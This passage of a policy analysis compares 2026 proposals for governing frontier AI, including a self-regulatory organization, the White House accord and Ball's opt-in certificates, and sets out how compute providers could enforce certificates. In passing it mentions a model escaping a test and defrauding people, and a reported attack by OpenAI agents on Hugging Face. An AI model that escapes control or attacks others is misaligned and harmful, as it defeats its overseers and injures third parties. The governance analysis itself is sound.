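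Officials then drafted an executive order to create an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had circulated inside the administration but had not moved forward. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models that month but kept the text private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

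On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft. The document is one page long and sets no penalties. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

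Trump then put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological threats, and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says it also told developers to report incidents.

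The six companies met the task force on 3 December and added dates to their commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

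The commitments are still voluntary, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work.

### Members, tests and sanctions

A rival design is older than all of these plans. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that developers could choose to seek certification from private bodies and receive protection from some lawsuits in return. The table compares it with the main plans of 2026:

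| Plan | Members | Who tests | Supervisor | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July version | Every US developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | The SRO's own staff | An agency built from CAISI | Extra tests or monitoring; fines or suspension of the model for serious breaches |
| Hassabis | Leading developers, voluntarily at first | The standards body, with government laboratories for national security risks | The federal government | None at first; later, possibly no release in the US without testing |
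| Treasury-backed plan | Not public | Not public | The SEC | Not public |
| Joint Commitment | Six signatories | The companies and auditors they hire | None | None |
| Ball | Developers that choose to join | Competing private bodies | The government, which authorises the bodies | Loss of the legal protection |

Accounts of Hassabis's plan differ slightly on timing. Kahn describes testing at least 30 days before release, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes submission up to 30 days before release. The difference matters to a developer trying to release before a rival, but neither version would stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

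Thomas would go further and require developers to pass safety tests before using a new model, even internally. Examiners would also look at how the developer chose its data and trained the model. If they found a violation, the SRO would first try to settle the case by getting the developer to fix the problem. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal, much as a broker can under FINRA.

Thomas also changed the board's design between April and July. The first version gave every member company a seat. In the second, developers would elect a smaller number of industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, which would make it hard for either to fill the board with allies. The agency could veto a candidate but not choose one.

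Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an AI self-regulatory organization. The proposals generally call for models to meet standards before release, but do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a decision. A compute provider would need those details before it could act on a certificate.

### What compute providers would do

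Thomas gives providers two jobs. The first is to pay for the SRO. Congress would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on compute, and providers would pass the cost on to their customers. The SRO would then depend less on any one developer, and companies running foreign or downloadable models on American hardware would contribute too.

If a 0.5% charge applied to all of AWS's sales, which were $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, AWS alone would collect about $230 million a quarter, or $920 million a year. By comparison, FINRA's annual budget is $1.3 billion. Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year, so the money from AWS could pay for several hundred engineers and the computers they need for testing.

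The charge could also give the SRO better information. To calculate the charge, providers would have to report how much compute they sold, and Congress could require them to break the figures down by customer. The SRO would then have much of the data it needs to notice a training run split among several clouds. But a developer with its own data centres buys little compute from providers, so the charge would miss that developer unless the law also covered internal use.

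The second job is to refuse to host foreign closed-weight models that the SRO has not certified. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the supervising agency might keep a register of those that pass its tests. A company that deployed one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

This part of Thomas's plan is certificate enforcement that applies to running finished models but not to renting chips for training. A cloud company can easily remove a foreign model from its own catalogue, but it will have more trouble noticing when a customer loads an unregistered model onto rented machines. American developers would answer directly to the SRO, and Thomas does not ask providers to refuse them chips.

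The other plans give providers even less to do, and no plan proposes a self-regulator for providers. Under Hassabis's proposal, providers could end up enforcing certificates if testing became compulsory, because clouds sell access to many models and could refuse any that had not passed. Kahn's account includes no such role. There is too little public information to classify the Treasury-backed plan, although a regulator modelled on FINRA could issue certificates for providers to check.

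The Joint Commitment does not clearly fit any of the three arrangements. Its signatories include Google and SpaceX, which both rent compute to Anthropic, and Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also signed. Stan reports that Nadella and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Oracle and CoreWeave did not sign either. Amazon and Microsoft have contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic worth more than $500 billion, so much of the compute that the two developers rent comes from companies that did not sign.

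Their signatures would not have changed much for their customers, because the commitments cover how a company controls its own models. Google, for example, did not promise to check anyone who rents its chips. Microsoft's missing signature does not show that it opposes outside testing, since Nadella had supported Hassabis's plan in July.

A provider could still use the accord in its own contracts. As a simple form of unilateral terms, Amazon, for example, could accept a large order only if the developer had hired an external auditor. One letter could confirm the hiring, but it would not show that the auditor had examined the model or found it safe.

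### Ball's opt-in certificates

Ball would give developers an incentive to join a private standards body instead of requiring them to. If a customer misused its model, a developer that met the body's standards would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits by injured people seeking damages. The government could authorise several such bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

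The protection would not cover everything. Ball thinks a company should probably face liability if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. OpenAI would therefore be unlikely to escape a case like the class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Ball considers compute controls unsuitable for governing AI development within the United States. Export controls aim to deny compute to adversaries, and denying it to the domestic economy would make no sense. Monitoring what chips compute would require a security weakness in every chip and might let the government spy on their users. It could also push AI work into an underground market, since people can already run capable models on their own machines and train modest ones on scattered hardware.

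These objections apply most strongly to monitoring inside chips and to limits on everyone's compute. Checking a certificate before accepting an order for tens of thousands of chips requires neither, and would affect only a few customers. The evasion objection still applies, although a frontier training run is much harder to hide than a small one.

Suppose compute providers refused to serve developers without one of Ball's certificates. A developer that declined certification would then lose its access to chips as well as its legal protection, so joining the scheme would hardly be voluntary. Competition among certifiers would also become riskier. If a provider had to accept a certificate from any authorised body, developers could all choose the most lenient one, much as General Motors could threaten to move its listing to Nasdaq.

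Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. In a similar scheme that Thomas describes, the government can withdraw recognition from an entire body after one member's safety lapse, which gives developers a reason to avoid bodies with careless members. Thomas doubts that this would work for a body with only a few members. A California bill, SB 813, takes a related approach in which a state commission would license independent organisations to verify AI companies. The companies would have no direct part in setting the standards, and participation would also be voluntary.

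Ball also prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. This approach would suit certificate enforcement, because a provider could check a company's certificate once for each order but would struggle to confirm which version of a model a customer was training. A company certificate could also cover models that the developer never releases.

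### Developers, providers or a public agency

Developers have the most expertise, and Thomas adds that they have some reason to police each other. A rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one member will usually want the SRO to enforce it. The threat that the agency will write a rule itself should also push the SRO to act.

This is probably not enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* expects Clayton to let the six signatories form an SRO, but warns that nobody will trust them if they alone define safety and judge their own work. The signatories would probably focus on whether AI can improve itself, help with cyber and biological attacks, or escape control. National security officials might also ask whether a model could reveal classified information, and civil society groups might ask whether it leaks personal data.

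Recent events support the warning. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI did not act on employees' security concerns in the months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that developers need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but finds that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

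Funding is a large part of the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations compares an SRO funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It recommends that only neutral funders outside the industry pay for writing safety standards, while AI companies could help fund shared testing equipment. Thomas's charge on compute would reduce any one developer's influence, but it would not meet this condition because the money would still come from AI spending. Google and Amazon, which own stakes in Anthropic, would also collect much of it.

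Providers have a different advantage in that they can withhold chips developers need. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that outside testers currently see a model only if its developer agrees. A provider could refuse more chips to a developer that would not let testers in, without having to understand the test results. But providers know less about AI safety than developers do, and their stakes in developers give them reasons to be lenient, so their best role is to put pressure on developers on someone else's behalf.

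A public agency can protect classified information and use legal powers that a private company lacks. Secrecy matters because tests may reveal new ways to attack computer networks, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. An agency must also answer to elected officials and the courts, which gives its orders more legitimacy than a private company's refusal.

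American officials have not made a strong case for this option in 2026. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, renamed by then, were reporting informally to a White House office. A developer might reasonably wonder whether such a centre would judge its model on the evidence or on the developer's relations with the President.

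Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an agency every advantage of an SRO, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. But Congress has repeatedly given these features to SROs and never to a direct regulator. The case for an SRO therefore depends on what Congress is likely to pass. Even an SRO may be too ambitious at present, because Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is deadlocked.

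In the most defensible design, an SRO with an independent majority would test models, an agency would decide on serious penalties, and providers would carry out the agency's orders. All three would still have weaknesses, but a lenient SRO could not stop the agency from acting, and a provider could not keep serving a valuable customer as a favour.

### An illustration of certificate enforcement

In this hypothetical example, which none of these authors proposed, Congress requires every frontier developer to hold a certificate from an SRO like the one Thomas describes. Providers must check a register before accepting an order for more than 10,000 AI chips. The certificate covers the whole company for a year, as long as the developer gives auditors access to new models on time. Only the supervising agency can order a provider to reduce service.

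A developer wants 100,000 chips for a 60-day training run. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the whole run will take about 4.1 × 10^26 operations.

| Day of the run | What happens | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before | The developer requests the chips. The provider verifies its identity and owners, finds a valid certificate in the register and accepts the order. | The developer divides the order into pieces below 10,000 chips, or uses its own data centre. |
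| 0 | Training starts. | The developer passed its last tests with a weaker model, so the certificate says little about this one. |
| 20 | The developer misses a deadline to give auditors an early version of the model. Its certificate lapses. | The SRO quietly extends the deadline for an important member. |
| 20–30 | The SRO sends written reasons and gives the developer ten days to comply. The register warns all providers. | Training continues, and the developer copies the partly trained model abroad. |
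| 30 | The agency orders providers to refuse new capacity and cut the training cluster to 25,000 chips. Chips that serve existing users stay on. | A provider acts slowly, or the agency refuses to act for political reasons. |
| 37 | The developer requests a hearing. | It asks a court to suspend the order at the same time. |
| 44 | An independent panel hears the appeal and decides. | The panel cannot tell whether the missing test matters. |

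Training continues at full speed during the ten days' notice, so the run goes from a third complete when the certificate lapses to half complete when the reduction starts. The smaller cluster then trains for 14 days at a quarter of the speed, which leaves the run 56% complete when the panel decides, compared with 73% if nobody had intervened. In an emergency, the agency would need to skip the notice and stop training on day 20.

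The SRO could also act too early. If the panel finds that the SRO made a mistake, the developer will have lost the equivalent of ten and a half days on the full cluster. That much computing is worth about $50 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, and the delay could cost far more if a rival released a better model first. Lawmakers would have to specify who bears the loss. But the developer can keep serving its customers while it waits, so the reduction is less likely than a complete cutoff to destroy its business before an appeal.

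Congress would also have to protect the provider by stating that following the agency's order is not a breach of contract that frees the developer from its minimum payments. Otherwise, the provider might have good financial reasons to challenge the order instead of carrying it out.

Some failures would remain even if everyone followed the procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that a certificate soon goes out of date when a system keeps changing. A dangerous developer could therefore have a valid entry in the register, and the provider would not be able to detect the mistake from its data.

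The procedure also depends on the developer renting its chips from somebody else. If Google's certificate lapsed, the agency would need its own inspectors to make sure Google slowed its training run.
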